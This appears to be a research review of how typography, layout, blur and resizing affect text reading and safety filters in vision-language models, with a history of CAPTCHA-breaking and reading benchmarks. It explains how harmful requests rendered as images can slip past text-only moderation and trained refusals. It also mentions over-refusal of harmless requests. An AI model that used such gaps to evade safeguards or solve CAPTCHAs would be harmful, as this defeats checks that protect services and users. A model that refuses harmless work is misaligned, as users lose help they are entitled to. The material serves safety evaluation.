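# How typography, layout and image degradation affect safety filters in vision-language models

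## How a model reads text in an image, and where safeguards act

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text. The models behind Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT are VLMs. People use them to read photographed letters, screenshots, scanned forms, street signs and memes, so many of the words a VLM receives are rendered text, words in the form of pixels instead of typed characters.

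Developers train VLMs to refuse some requests, such as those for help with violence or fraud, and many add filters that check what users send and what the model answers. A harmful request should get the same response whether a user types it or sends it as an image, and a harmless request should get an answer either way. In experiments, however, the response often changes with the font, letter size, position of the words on the page, or blur and noise in the image. This can happen because the model did not read the words, or because it read them but did not apply its safeguards. Knowing how the model processes an image before it answers helps to distinguish these two causes.

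### From pixels to visual tokens

A picture goes through five steps: resizing, division into patches, a vision encoder, projection into visual tokens, and the language model.

The first step is resizing, which users rarely notice. Vohra and Xu (2026) measured it in *Know When to Zoom* for seven models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba. A photo of 4000 by 3000 pixels is reduced to 2212 by 1659 for Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, so a letter 20 pixels tall shrinks to about 11 pixels. OpenAI's default setting keeps the same photo at full size but rejects any image that needs more than 30,000 patches of 32 by 32 pixels, a limit also given in OpenAI's guide to image inputs. Google instead caps the number of tokens per image, at 1,120 by default for the two Gemini models in the study.

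Some models resize every image to one fixed size. Gemma 3, an open model from Google, uses 896 by 896 pixels. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), its encoder divides each image into 4,096 patches, and the model averages these down to 256 visual tokens. Each token covers 56 by 56 pixels. A fixed-size model discards the extra resolution of a larger original, as *Seeing is Free, Speaking is Not* (2026) points out. Alibaba's Qwen series dropped the fixed size with Qwen2-VL, according to *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026), and in its later models the number of tokens grows with the size of the image.

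The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes an open model that illustrates the other steps. The model's vision encoder, a SigLIP-2 neural network, turns each patch of 16 by 16 pixels into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the patch and, to some degree, its surroundings. A smaller network, the merger, compresses the vectors from each two-by-two block of patches into one vector, called a visual token, which has the same length as the vectors the language model uses for typed words. The language model processes visual and typed tokens in one sequence and writes its answer. Qwen3-VL also adds features from three levels of the encoder to the first three layers of the language model, which helps preserve visual detail.

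Each visual token in this chain represents a square of the image, which may hold part of a letter or several lines of print. No step converts the pictured letters into text characters, a task called optical character recognition (OCR) that a separate program usually performs. Qwen3-VL learned to read from examples, including 30 million images with OCR annotations and about 30 million synthetic ones in additional languages.

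### How much text one token covers

Token counts for the 8-billion-parameter version, Qwen3-VL-8B, come from *The Uncontrolled Variable* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether attaching blank canvases to typed requests changed refusals.

| Square canvas | Patches of 16 × 16 pixels | Visual tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 256 pixels | 16 × 16 = 256 | 8 × 8 = 64 |
| 512 pixels | 32 × 32 = 1,024 | 16 × 16 = 256 |
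| 1536 pixels | 96 × 96 = 9,216 | 48 × 48 = 2,304 |

These counts agree with the formula for Qwen3-VL in *VTCBench* (2025), a benchmark that presents long texts as images:

visual tokens = (height × width) ÷ (16 × 16 × 4)

Each token therefore covers 32 by 32 pixels, regardless of canvas size. In Claude, each token covers 28 by 28 pixels, according to Anthropic's documentation.

The amount of text that fits into such a square depends on the font size. *Reading Between the Pixels* (Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg, 2026) used black sans-serif letters at sizes from 6 to 28 pixels on a white canvas of 1024 by 1024 pixels. With ordinary line spacing, about 1.2 times the font size, the 32-pixel height of one token fits four lines of 6-pixel text or slightly less than one line of 28-pixel text. If an average letter is half as wide as the font size, one token covers about fifty letters at 6 pixels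 and about two at 28 pixels.

The encoder also passes information between patches, so this arithmetic alone does not give the size at which models stop reading text reliably. Vohra and Xu measured that size by printing random five-character codes on gray canvases and finding the capital-letter height at which a model reads half the codes correctly. On a canvas of 1024 by 768 pixels, this height was 6 pixels or less for every model. On a canvas of 8000 by 6000 pixels, which most services shrink, it rose to 12.0 pixels for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 13.2 pixels for Gemini 3.8 Flash at its default resolution.

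These figures are the heights of capital letters, which are smaller than the font size. In a common sans-serif font, a capital's height is about 70% of the font size, so a 6-pixel font has capitals about 4 pixels tall. That is at or just below the limit for the models in the eye exam, even on the small canvas. A model may still recover some of the words in ordinary sentences at this size, because they contain more clues than random codes.

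### Where safeguards can act

A system built on a VLM can check a request at five points. Three of the checks usually rely on a guard classifier, a separate model that labels inputs or outputs as safe or unsafe.

| Safeguard | What it examines | Does rendered text reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| Guard classifier on typed input | The typed part of the request | No |
| Guard classifier on the image | The pixels | Yes, but it may not be able to judge the words |
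| OCR followed by a text check | The characters that the OCR program extracts | Yes, as far as the OCR program can read it |
| Trained refusal in the model | Visual tokens and typed tokens together | Yes, as far as the model can read it |
| Check on the output | The model's answer | Only if the answer repeats it |

OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) describes some form of all five in the first widely available version of GPT-4 that accepted images. OpenAI kept the classifiers it already used to monitor typed inputs and outputs, and added a check for explicit pictures. It trained the model to refuse harmful combinations of text and image. It also ran images through an OCR tool and calculated moderation scores for the resulting text, to stop users from avoiding the text safeguards by putting their words into a picture.

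An image classifier can process an image that contains text without the words affecting its score. OpenAI's current moderation model, omni-moderation-latest, scores both text and images for violence, self-harm and most sexual content. Its categories for hate, harassment and illicit advice cover text only, and an image sent alone gets a score of 0 in them. A developer who wants to cover rendered text in these categories needs another check, such as OCR. The scores do not block anything by themselves. The vision-language model still writes its answer, and the developer decides what to do with a flagged one.

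An OCR step has its own weakness, because the OCR program and the VLM process the image separately and can extract different text. If the VLM can read a slanted or handwritten line that the OCR program cannot, the text check never examines that line. In the opposite case, the check may flag words that the VLM did not recover.

Trained refusal avoids this mismatch, since the same model reads the words and generates the response. Its reliability then depends on whether the model treats words from visual tokens as it treats typed ones. OpenAI tested this in 2023 with screenshots of text from its refusal tests, and the system refused 100% of them. That figure covers the model and the surrounding refusal system together, so it does not show how often the model alone would have refused. Balakrishnan and colleagues turned off the guardrails around the three hosted models in their study, so their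 results mostly concern trained refusal.

A check on the output does not depend on font or blur, because it examines only what the model wrote. It can catch a harmful answer even when every earlier check missed the request. However, when an application shows an answer word by word, OpenAI's moderation scores arrive only after the model has finished. A proper refusal can also trigger a flag if it discusses the harmful subject.

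### Reading failure, safeguard failure and unnecessary refusal

A reading failure occurs when the model does not recover the words in the image. For example, a user sends a blurred photo of a shopping list that says "oat milk", and the model reports "goat milk".

A safeguard failure occurs when the model reads harmful words correctly but does not respond as its safety rules require. As a harmless analogy, suppose a school's homework assistant must not solve questions from the weekly quiz. A pupil uploads a photo of the quiz. The assistant copies out the question correctly, which shows that it read the words, but then solves it despite the rule.

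An unnecessary refusal, which many papers call over-refusal, happens when a model refuses a harmless request. For example, a user might send a screenshot that asks how to kill a frozen program, and the model might decline because of the word "kill".

Safety tests often report only one number, the harmful compliance rate. This is the share of harmful requests that the model helps with, and many papers call it the attack success rate. A low rate is good news for whoever runs the system that day, but it does not show that a safeguard worked. If a model gives no harmful help with requests it cannot read, then

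harmful compliance rate = share of requests read × share of those requests that the model helps with

Suppose one model reads every harmful request in a set of images and helps with 10% of them. Another reads only 20% of the requests and helps with half of those. Both have a harmful compliance rate of 10%, but the second has much weaker safeguards. If its developer improved only its ability to read text in images, its rate could rise to 50%.

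A model can appear safe because it failed to read a harmful request. Balakrishnan and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 helped with 1.2% of harmful requests in 6-pixel text and 21.6% in 10-pixel text. The model probably could not read many of the 6-pixel requests, since there is no obvious reason a safeguard would work best on tiny letters, and the researchers place the start of reliable reading at around 8 to 10 pixels. *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025), a safety benchmark for models that take sound and images, includes cases in which a model misunderstood a request and an automated judge rated the confused answer as safe. It recommends checking comprehension before scoring safety.

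*Text2VLM* (2025) turns text-only safety tests into tests with images and reports an "understanding rate" alongside the rate of unsafe answers. Open models often failed to understand the converted requests. When they did understand, they refused less often than with typed text, a weakness that a single overall rate could have hidden. The understanding rate is imperfect because it counts every refusal as understanding, and a model can refuse an image it has not read.

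A model can read a request correctly and try to help, but still answer badly. Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Not Thinking*, gave models harmless questions as typed text and as images. When the questions were images, the models wrote answers 5 to 19 times shorter and often skipped the reasoning. If this also happens with harmful requests, a judge may count a short, useless answer as safe even though no safeguard acted.

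### Typography, layout and degradation

The features of a picture that can change reading or refusal fall into three groups.

Typography includes font, size, and whether the text is printed or handwritten. In *Reading, Not Thinking*, the choice of font alone changed accuracy by up to 47 percentage points, and handwriting lowered accuracy the most. *VISTA-Bench* (2026) also found that very small letters and a brush-script font reduced understanding. In *Reading ≠ Seeing* (2026), four leading models read the words in an image correctly but misidentified the font, size and style, so a model's own description of the lettering is a poor guide to these effects.

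Layout covers where the words are placed, where the lines break, and what surrounds the text, such as an empty page, a poster or a photograph. It can cause errors even when every letter is clear. In 2023, OpenAI's testers found that GPT-4V sometimes merged two separate pieces of text that were close together in a diagram, producing terms that did not exist.

Degradation covers damage to the finished picture from blur, noise, low contrast, rotation and low resolution. Balakrishnan and colleagues applied two strengths of blur, random noise, halved contrast, and rotations of 30 and 90 degrees to text in the same 20-pixel font. OpenAI lists small text and rotated text among the weaknesses of its current models.

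Typography, layout and degradation overlap, which makes experiments harder to interpret. Halving the resolution of a picture also halves the height of its letters in pixels, so a test of degradation also tests letter size. Enlarging the letters moves the line breaks and can push words off the page. *VISTA-Bench* found that very large text sometimes lowered performance slightly, and attributed this to the changed layout. Balakrishnan and colleagues used only requests that fit on the canvas at 28 pixels, their largest text size, so that no words would run off the page.

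## CAPTCHA experiments: text that people can read and machines cannot

A CAPTCHA is a test meant to be easy for people and hard for machines. The first widely used ones showed distorted letters and asked the user to type them. Their designers tested people and computers on the same kinds of image to find out how much distortion each could handle. The same comparison is useful in safety research. When a model misreads a distorted request, having a person read the same image helps show whether the words were still legible.

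### From damaged documents to CAPTCHAs

Early OCR programs read clean print well but made many errors on damaged print. In *Impact of Image Quality in Machine Print Optical Character Recognition*, Garris, Janet and Klein (1997) tested OCR on pages of the 1994 Federal Register, the US government's official journal, and found character error rates from 1% to 74%, depending on print and image quality. Other researchers built statistical models of the damage that printing, copying and scanning do to a page. They could then add a chosen amount of damage to a clean page and count the extra errors.

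Website owners wanted a task that programs would fail. In 1997 the DEC Systems Research Center invented a test to stop programs from submitting web addresses to the search engine AltaVista, according to *Building Segmentation Based Human-Friendly Human Interaction Proofs (HIPs)* (Chellapilla, Larson and colleagues, 2005). In 2001 Coates, Baird and Fateman proposed degraded print as a "reverse Turing test", in which a computer replaces the human judge who, in Alan Turing's original test, asks questions to tell a computer from a person.

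Luis von Ahn and colleagues named these tests CAPTCHA, short for "completely automated public Turing test to tell computers and humans apart". In *reCAPTCHA*, von Ahn, Maurer and colleagues later used scanned words from damaged old books as challenges, choosing words that OCR had failed to recognize. Users' answers helped to digitize the books.

By 2005 designers had a numerical target. People should pass about 90% of the time, and programs no more than once in 10,000 attempts.

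### One distortion at a time

Researchers searched for a distortion that met this target by increasing its strength in steps and plotting human and machine accuracy at each step. In *Computers beat Humans at Single Character Recognition*, Chellapilla, Larson and colleagues (2005) ran seven such experiments at Microsoft. They used capital letters and digits in 30-point Times, leaving out five characters that are easy to confuse, such as O and 0. In each experiment, they trained a neural network on 90,000 distorted characters and tested it on 10,000 others. They also showed distorted characters, each in its own box, to 44 employees of a large software company.

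| Distortion | People | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Small ripples along the strokes | Accurate up to level 40, poor from level 60 | Above 99.5% up to level 60, over 96% at level 80 |
| Bending and stretching of the whole letter | Above 85% at every level | Slightly better than people |
| Thin arcs across the letter | Accurate up to a density of 1.5, then a quick fall | Above 95% at every density |
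| Thick arcs across the letter | Rapid fall | Rapid fall, but better than people |
| Thick arcs beside the letter | Near 100% | Near 100% |
| Thin arcs in the background color | Near 100% | Near 100% |
| Thick arcs in the background color | Slight fall above a density of 1.5 | Almost no change |

The network did at least as well as people in every experiment. The curves suggest that people and the network both failed on thick arcs because too little of each letter remained to identify it. Strong ripples left enough information for the network but made the letters hard for people, so human accuracy is not an upper limit on what a machine can recover.

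The experiments varied one distortion at a time, but every character also had small random changes in position, size and angle, and the experiments with arcs added slight warping. The curves therefore show the effect of each distortion on text that was already a little irregular.

The results also depend on training. The network had been trained on the same distortion it met in the test, whereas standard OCR programs, built for clean scans, failed quickly on warped or cluttered letters. *Text-based CAPTCHA Strengths and Weaknesses* (Bursztein, Martin and Mitchell, 2011) reports that two simple classifiers trained only on upright letters could not recognize rotated ones. Chellapilla and colleagues' network, which was trained on rotated letters, made no errors at angles up to 45 degrees.

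### Locating letters and recognizing them

A program that reads a whole CAPTCHA must locate each character, a task called segmentation, and then recognize it. The experiments above tested only recognition, because each character had its own box. Chellapilla and colleagues measured both steps in their study of CAPTCHAs from real websites.

| CAPTCHA | Images with letters correctly located | Letters recognized once located | Average length | Images solved |
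|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mailblocks | 88.8% | 95.9% | 7 | 66.2% |
| Register.com | 95.4% | 87.1% | 5 | 47.8% |
| Yahoo, second version | 58.4% | 95.2% | 5 | 45.7% |
| Yahoo, first version | 56.2% | 90.3% | 4.8 | 34.4% |
| Ticketmaster | 16.6% | 82.3% | 6.23 | 4.9% |
| Google | 10.2% | 89.3% | 6.5 | 4.9% |

The last column follows from the others:

images solved = share with letters located × (share of letters recognized)^length

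The program recognized individual letters about equally well across sites, but its success at separating them, called segmentation, varied a lot. Google's letters were no harder to recognize than Register.com's, but Google's were so close together that they often touched, and the program rarely found where one ended and the next began. The program still solved all six tests far more often than the target of one success in 10,000.

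People find the boundaries between letters much more easily than computers do. Chellapilla and colleagues designed two new tests that surrounded the letters with arcs resembling parts of other letters. In a study, 38 participants identified about 90% of the characters in both tests. The researchers expected these designs to be hard for computers to read, but had not yet run a program on them.

A VLM has no separate step for locating letters, so an experimenter cannot directly measure how often it locates letters correctly and how often it recognizes them. Comparing well-spaced letters with crowded ones, and clean letters with damaged ones, can still show which problem causes more errors.

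### The end of text CAPTCHAs as a barrier

Crowded letters did not protect CAPTCHAs for long. In 2011 Bursztein and colleagues tested one program on 15 CAPTCHAs from popular websites. They considered the old target of one success in 10,000 too ambitious and counted a CAPTCHA as broken if a program solved at least 1% of the images it tried. By this standard, the program broke 13 of the 15, including eBay's, which used crowded letters, and failed only on Google's CAPTCHA and reCAPTCHA. It solved at least half of the images from five sites. By an optimistic estimate, people solved between 72% and 98% of the images on five of the sites.

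In the same study, a mixture of five complex fonts reduced the success rates of two simple classifiers to 59% and 62%. The researchers recommended using several fonts because the variety made the letters harder to recognize and their widths harder to predict.

Programs of this period usually had to be adjusted for each website. *The End is Nigh* (2014) presented a general method that located and recognized letters at the same time. Without such adjustments, it solved 51% of eBay's images, 22% of reCAPTCHA's 2013 images and 5% of Yahoo's. Bursztein and colleagues now say this general approach has made the attack techniques and design advice in their 2011 paper obsolete.

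Google was still working on CAPTCHAs in 2014, but to make them easier for people. *Easy Does It* (2014) describes two new designs for Google, based on a test of different features with more than 27,000 respondents.

All of these figures are historical and come from programs that researchers built or trained to solve CAPTCHAs, not from general models that also answer questions and follow safety rules.

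### How vision-language models do on CAPTCHAs

Many newer CAPTCHAs require users to select pictures, click on a point or move a puzzle piece, so a model's score no longer measures reading alone. In *COGNITION*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested seven configurations of six models released in 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 378 CAPTCHAs of 18 types. None of these types appears to be a classic test of distorted letters.

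On average, the models solved 42.3% of the CAPTCHAs on the first attempt with the original instructions, and 43.4% with instructions adapted to each type. GPT-5 did best, with 60.7%. The models were good at recognizing objects and matching pictures, but with both sets of instructions they averaged below 20% on six types, including adding up dice, clicking icons in order and placing a dot at the end of a path.

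Wang and colleagues treated 40% as the level at which a CAPTCHA no longer offers much protection, because a program can try again. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

At 40% per attempt, three attempts succeed 78% of the time.

Many failures on the hard types had little to do with recognition. When GPT-5 had to click icons in order, it generally described the correct order but chose points outside the accepted area. An overall score doesn't separate these failures from recognition failures, just as a single harmful compliance rate doesn't show whether a model read the request. The researchers then changed an animal-selection test that GPT-5 had solved more than 95% of the time, so that the solver had to click on each of the animal's visible eyes instead of choosing pictures of the animal. GPT-5's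 success rate fell to zero, although the pictures were no blurrier.

Wu, Xue and colleagues (2025) included three kinds of distorted text among the 20 types of CAPTCHA in *MCA-Bench*. They fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on each type and compared it with people.

| CAPTCHA in *MCA-Bench* | Trained model | People |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted words | 98.5% | 84.0% |
| Arithmetic in distorted characters | 69.5% | 98.5% |
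| Classic distorted characters | 32.0% | 92.0% |
| Selecting inverted letters | 52.0% | 94.0% |
| Selecting rotated letters | 33.5% | 74.5% |

The researchers summarize the model's scores as above 96% on simple tasks and as low as 2.5% on complex ones. It scored 2.5% on a task that required selecting the answer to a sum, but only 1.5% on a puzzle with swapped pieces. The results for distorted text are more informative about reading than these extremes. The model was better than people at reading distorted words but much worse at reading classic characters. This is probably because a model can use its knowledge of words to fill in an unclear letter, which it can't do with a random string. The images also differed in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate this effect.

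### Where people still read better

*Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues, 2026) uses a font that draws one letter in thin outlines and another in soft shading at the same position. In the paper's example, the outlines spell "SORRY ROBOT" and the shading spells "HAPPY HUMAN". Its dataset, Decoy-Bench, contains 300 such images, with an average of 17 characters per text.

The researchers tested two models each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic: GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra, Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5. Each model saw the images at two sizes and received either a simple request to transcribe the text or detailed instructions for reading both layers. Ten people each read a fifth of the same images, so two people read each image. The table gives the share of texts copied without error, with the range across all models and instructions.

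| Image size | Layer | People | Six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 × 512 pixels | Sharp outlines | 99.7% | 80.3–99.7% |
| 512 × 512 pixels | Soft shading | 96.3% | 0–1.0% |
| 64 × 64 pixels | Sharp outlines | 0% | 0% |
| 64 × 64 pixels | Soft shading | 98.7% | 93.7–100% |

The change at the smaller size occurs because shrinking an image from 512 to 64 pixels turns each 8-by-8 block of pixels into a single pixel. If a black line one pixel wide crosses a white block, it covers 8 of the 64 pixels. Simple averaging then makes the new pixel only one-eighth of the way from white to black, so the line almost disappears. Soft shading changes little across a block, so its brightness stays nearly the same. The outlines consist of high spatial frequencies, or fine detail, which shrinking removes first, while the shading consists of low ones.

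This explains why nobody could read the outlines at 64 pixels. It does not fully explain why the models missed the shading at 512 pixels, where both layers were present, even though they could recognize the shaded letters at 64 pixels. İncidelen and colleagues suggest that the models may prioritize fine detail when coarse detail is also available. They did not test the shading alone at 512 pixels, so the outlines and the larger size could both have contributed.

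The detailed instructions told the models that there were two texts and explained how to look for the second. Both Gemini models then returned nearly two texts per image on average, but the second was almost never correct. Sometimes a model recovered a few shaded letters and guessed the rest. More often it produced a phrase unrelated to the image, despite an instruction not to guess. An experimenter who used transcription to check reading, but did not know the correct text, could have mistaken these answers for successful reading.

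For safety tests, the image size that matters is the one the model receives after any resizing, because a person viewing the original may see details missing from the resized version. İncidelen and colleagues mention stamps, watermarks and archival documents as everyday cases of overlapping text, but did not test any.

People also read cut-up or overlapping characters better than models do. In *Visible Yet Unreadable*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) cut up the characters of 100 four-character Chinese idioms and joined pieces of different characters. They also split 100 eight-letter English words into halves, such as "hard" and "ware", and printed a red half over a green one. Ten native readers of the relevant script identified everything correctly. The best model result was about 5% for the idioms and 20% for the English words, even with instructions that explained how the images were made.

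Some English words were much harder for models than others. No model recognized "hardware", while the success rate for "keyboard" was 55.6%, although people found them equally easy. The models included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which newer versions have replaced, so the percentages may be out of date.

A third test used ASCII art, in which typed symbols form the outlines of large letters. *Perceptual Gaps* (Chong, 2026) tested models on 500 random strings of 7 to 15 characters in more than 50 styles. None of the models, which included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, copied a single string correctly from an image. They also failed when they received the symbols as typed text, so the difficulty was not limited to processing images. Chong expects most people to read these strings correctly, but a measured human score on the same strings would be stronger evidence of a gap.

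### Wrong answers, unreadable text and refusals

A model that does not solve a CAPTCHA may have misread it, been unable to read it, or refused because the request looked like an attempt to get past a security check. A simple pass rate counts all three as failures.

Bursztein and colleagues used two measures that could help separate refusals from misreadings. Coverage is the share of CAPTCHAs that a program tries to answer, and precision is the share of those answers that are correct. They introduced coverage because a program may skip images when its confidence is low, but the same calculation works for a VLM that refuses. If a model refuses 40 of 100 CAPTCHAs and solves 54 of the other 60, its coverage is 60% and its precision is 90%. A second model that attempts all 100 and solves 54 has a precision of 54%. Both models have a pass rate of 54%, but the first is far more accurate when it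 answers.

The instructions in an experiment also affect what a failure means. Chong told models to make their best guess if the characters were unclear, which turns uncertainty into wrong answers. İncidelen and colleagues told them to report only what they could read and allowed an empty answer. Participants in Chellapilla and colleagues' studies of whole CAPTCHAs could press a button marked "unreadable". In *COGNITION*, Wang and colleagues discarded some responses that contained text outside the required format, and these could have included refusals written as ordinary sentences.

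An "unreadable" answer option separates uncertainty from error, but refusals need their own category. Otherwise, an experimenter may mistake a model's refusal for an inability to read the text.

### What carries over to safety tests

The graded distortion used in CAPTCHA experiments also works well for testing safety filters. A test with only clean and heavily blurred text can show that a model's response changes, but not where the change begins. With several levels of distortion, an experimenter can compare the level at which transcription starts to fail with the level at which refusals change. If refusals change while transcription is still accurate, misreading is unlikely to be the cause.

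A human baseline is useful too, provided the report describes the people and the viewing conditions. All 44 participants in Chellapilla and colleagues' comparison with the neural network had normal or corrected vision. May (2005) pointed out in *Inaccessibility of CAPTCHA* that CAPTCHAs are a major problem for people who are blind, have low vision or have dyslexia. In Decoy-Bench, people had no time limit and could choose their distance from the screen. "Readable by people" can therefore mean readable by someone with good eyesight after careful study, rather than at a glance.

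The accuracy figures carry over less well, because many CAPTCHAs use short random strings and require every character to be correct. If a reader recognizes each letter independently with 95% accuracy, it reads an eight-letter string correctly only 66% of the time. In an ordinary sentence, the same error rate may not obscure the meaning. A reader can correct "pleose send the repurt" from context, but nothing in a random code shows which letter is wrong.

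The random codes in Vohra and Xu's test of letter size have the same limitation. Safety tests therefore need transcriptions of the actual sentences, or of harmless sentences of similar length and wording.

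## Reading tests: how font, handwriting, resolution and noise change what models read and answer

The simplest way to test whether a model can read the text in an image is to ask it to transcribe the text. A researcher can also ask a question that depends on the text and score the answer. The two measures often disagree. A model may copy a math problem perfectly and then solve it incorrectly, or misread a word and still choose the right answer. The experiments below all use harmless material, such as web pages, receipts and exam questions, so refusals have little effect on the results.

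### Models that correct text instead of copying it

A faithful transcription of a page containing "prbolem" keeps the misspelling, but a VLM may write "problem" because its language model has learned which words are likely. In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They took 1,455 one-page texts in English, Chinese and Korean from the web, changed about 5% of the characters, and printed the pages in a 9-point serif font. The altered characters were all legible, so a system that copied the pages exactly could get everything right.

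The test has four conditions. The Chinese pages have no scrambled version.

| Condition | Change to selected words | "standard" becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | standard |
| Scrambled | The inner letters change places | sdanartd |
| Random | Random letters replace all the letters | xkpmewqi |
| Visually similar | Lookalikes replace some letters | stsndord |

The researchers tested eight general VLMs, five VLMs specialized in OCR, and two traditional OCR programs. They scored each transcription by its word error rate, which is the number of inserted, deleted and substituted words divided by the number of words in the correct text. The table shows how many percentage points higher this rate was on altered English pages than on the originals. The last column shows how often a system that transcribed a scrambled word incorrectly wrote the original word instead.

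| System | Scrambled | Visually similar | Random | Errors that restored the original word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesseract (traditional OCR) | +0.17 | +0.72 | +0.20 | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +0.13 | +0.23 | −0.01 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | +1.94 | +1.98 | +0.59 | 24.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | +3.31 | +3.04 | +1.33 | 31.3% |
| olmOCR-2-7B (specialized in OCR) | +3.42 | +2.48 | +0.76 | 58.6% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | +6.90 | +6.77 | +3.21 | 46.4% |

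Traditional OCR programs were hardly affected, which Lee and colleagues attribute to their having no language model to suggest a more likely word. Gemini 3 Flash did just as well, so a general VLM can transcribe text without changing it.

The percentages in the last column are shares of the words that a system copied incorrectly, not of all the scrambled words. The model olmOCR-2-7B made errors on 4.8% of the scrambled words. If 58.6% of those errors restored the original word, it silently corrected about 3% of all the scrambled words.

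The altered words also caused errors elsewhere on the page. Qwen3-VL-4B made errors on 0.40% of the words on original pages and 2.93% of the unaltered words on scrambled pages, about seven times the rate. For Gemini 3 Flash, the rate rose only from 0.35% to 0.41%.

To see which words a model corrects, the researchers highlighted one word on each of 500 English pages and asked Qwen3-VL-4B to read it. The model restored 4.9% of the scrambled words, 6.0% of the words with lookalike letters, and none of the random strings. Among scrambled words, it restored 8% to 10% of those with four to six letters and none with eight or more. In several layers, the model gave more attention to the scrambled word than to the original, so it probably did not just overlook the change. Of the 20 scrambled words it restored, 19 were among the quarter whose internal representation changed least when scrambled.

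In a safety test, a fluent transcription may therefore be partly a guess. If the model guesses the request correctly, its safeguards should still apply, but only a comparison with the correct text will reveal a wrong guess, as with the invented phrases in Decoy-Bench. Lee and colleagues altered letters but left them clearly visible. They did not test blur, which can remove the information a model needs to copy a letter.

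### Blur, noise and other damage

In *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?*, Cheng, Wu and Chang (2026) studied damaged images using OCR-Robust, a benchmark of 812 samples, each an image with a question. Documents, receipts, signs, screenshots, handwriting and written math problems make up 482 of the samples, and charts, tables and geometry diagrams make up the other 330. Models are scored on their answers and do not have to transcribe the text.

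The researchers first tested six models on 100 questions with 18 kinds of image damage. To make the effects easier to compare, they used a measure of how different two pictures look and set each kind of damage to change the image by a similar amount. The table shows the average share of a model's original accuracy that each kind of damage removed. For example, a fall in accuracy from 80% to 60% is a 25% loss.

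| Damage | Average loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| Pixelation | 46.1% |
| Glass blur, as if through textured glass | 44.5% |
| Elastic warping | 31.0% |
| Motion blur | 29.2% |
| Out-of-focus blur | 26.9% |
| Color shift, with the red, green and blue layers out of line | 23.0% |
| Snow | 21.7% |
| Slight rotation | 14.2% |
| Scattered black and white pixels | 14.0% |
| Gaussian noise, a fine random grain | 11.9% |
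| Changed brightness | 5.8% |
| Reduced contrast | 4.4% |

Blur and warping did much more harm than noise or low contrast, probably because they change the shapes of letters, while a pale letter keeps its shape. Rotation had a small effect, but the tilts were only about 2 to 6 degrees, far smaller than the rotations Balakrishnan and colleagues used.

For the full benchmark, Cheng and colleagues chose glass blur, motion blur, elastic warping, color shift and snow, each at three severities. They wanted different types of damage that would separate strong models from weak ones. They left out pixelation because it soon made the characters unrecognizable.

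The five kinds of damage at three severities give 15 conditions, which the researchers summarize with two retention measures:

average retention = mean over the 15 conditions of (accuracy on damaged images ÷ accuracy on clean images)

worst-case retention = lowest accuracy in any condition ÷ accuracy on clean images

A ratio above 1 counts as 1 in the average, so a chance gain in one condition cannot offset a loss in another. The researchers also combine clean accuracy, average retention and worst-case retention into an index, the cube root of their product.

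GPT-5.2, for example, correctly answered 74.7% of questions about clean documents. Its worst-case retention was 0.799, so its accuracy fell to about 60% (0.799 × 74.7%) under the most harmful condition.

| System | Accuracy on clean documents | Average retention, documents | Worst case, documents | Worst case, charts and tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.7% | 0.986 | 0.920 | 0.860 |
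| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 79.7% | 0.961 | 0.875 | 0.624 |
| GPT-5.2 | 74.7% | 0.911 | 0.799 | 0.717 |
| GPT-5.1 | 60.6% | 0.986 | 0.882 | 0.762 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 54.2% | 0.903 | 0.770 | 0.632 |
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.5, then GPT-5.1 | 52.9% | 0.902 | 0.753 | 0.805 |

In this table, "documents" means the whole first group of 482 images, and "charts and tables" means the other 330. Across all 18 systems, worst-case retention averaged 0.826 for documents and 0.676 for charts and tables. Color shift was one of the main reasons for the difference. At the highest severity, a shift of 5 pixels, several models lost more than 40% of their accuracy on charts, tables and diagrams.

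In the last row, a separate OCR model extracted the text and GPT-5.1 answered from that text alone. Under the most harmful condition, it answered about 40% of the document questions correctly, compared with about 53% when it saw the image itself. The same gap could weaken a safety check that relies on OCR, but the researchers tried only one OCR model, and others might do better.

In a small test with GPT-5.1, adding both pixelation and snow to images lowered accuracy by 12.7 points, almost twice the sum of their separate effects. Other pairs lowered accuracy by less than the sum of their separate effects, perhaps because both kinds of damage made the same questions unanswerable.

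OCR-Robust reveals little about handwriting. Only 30 of its samples are handwritten, and the researchers do not report a separate score for them.

Its scores are also an imperfect measure of reading. A newer model, GPT-5.4, answered about 17% of the questions correctly without seeing the image, often because the question already contained the necessary numbers. Models can also fail on text they can read. The standard prompt asked for only the answer, but when the researchers asked Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct to reason step by step, its accuracy on clean documents rose from 54% to 79%. The images were the same, so many of its earlier mistakes probably had little to do with legibility.

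### The same question as typed text and as an image

A direct way to measure the effect of the image is to ask the same question as text and as an image, as *Text2VLM* does with harmful requests. *Same Content, Different Answers* (van Sprang, Samson and colleagues, 2025) tests 15 models on its benchmark REST ("Render-Equivalence Stress Tests"), which presents each question as typed text, as an image, and with one part typed and the other in an image.

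The questions came from academic exams (MMLU), school science tests (ARC) and math word problems (GSM-Symbolic). The researchers also wrote 150 new equation puzzles that no model could have memorized. To make reading easy, they set the text in black DejaVu Sans, a plain sans-serif font, on a white background at high resolution. They left out long questions and those with complex mathematical notation.

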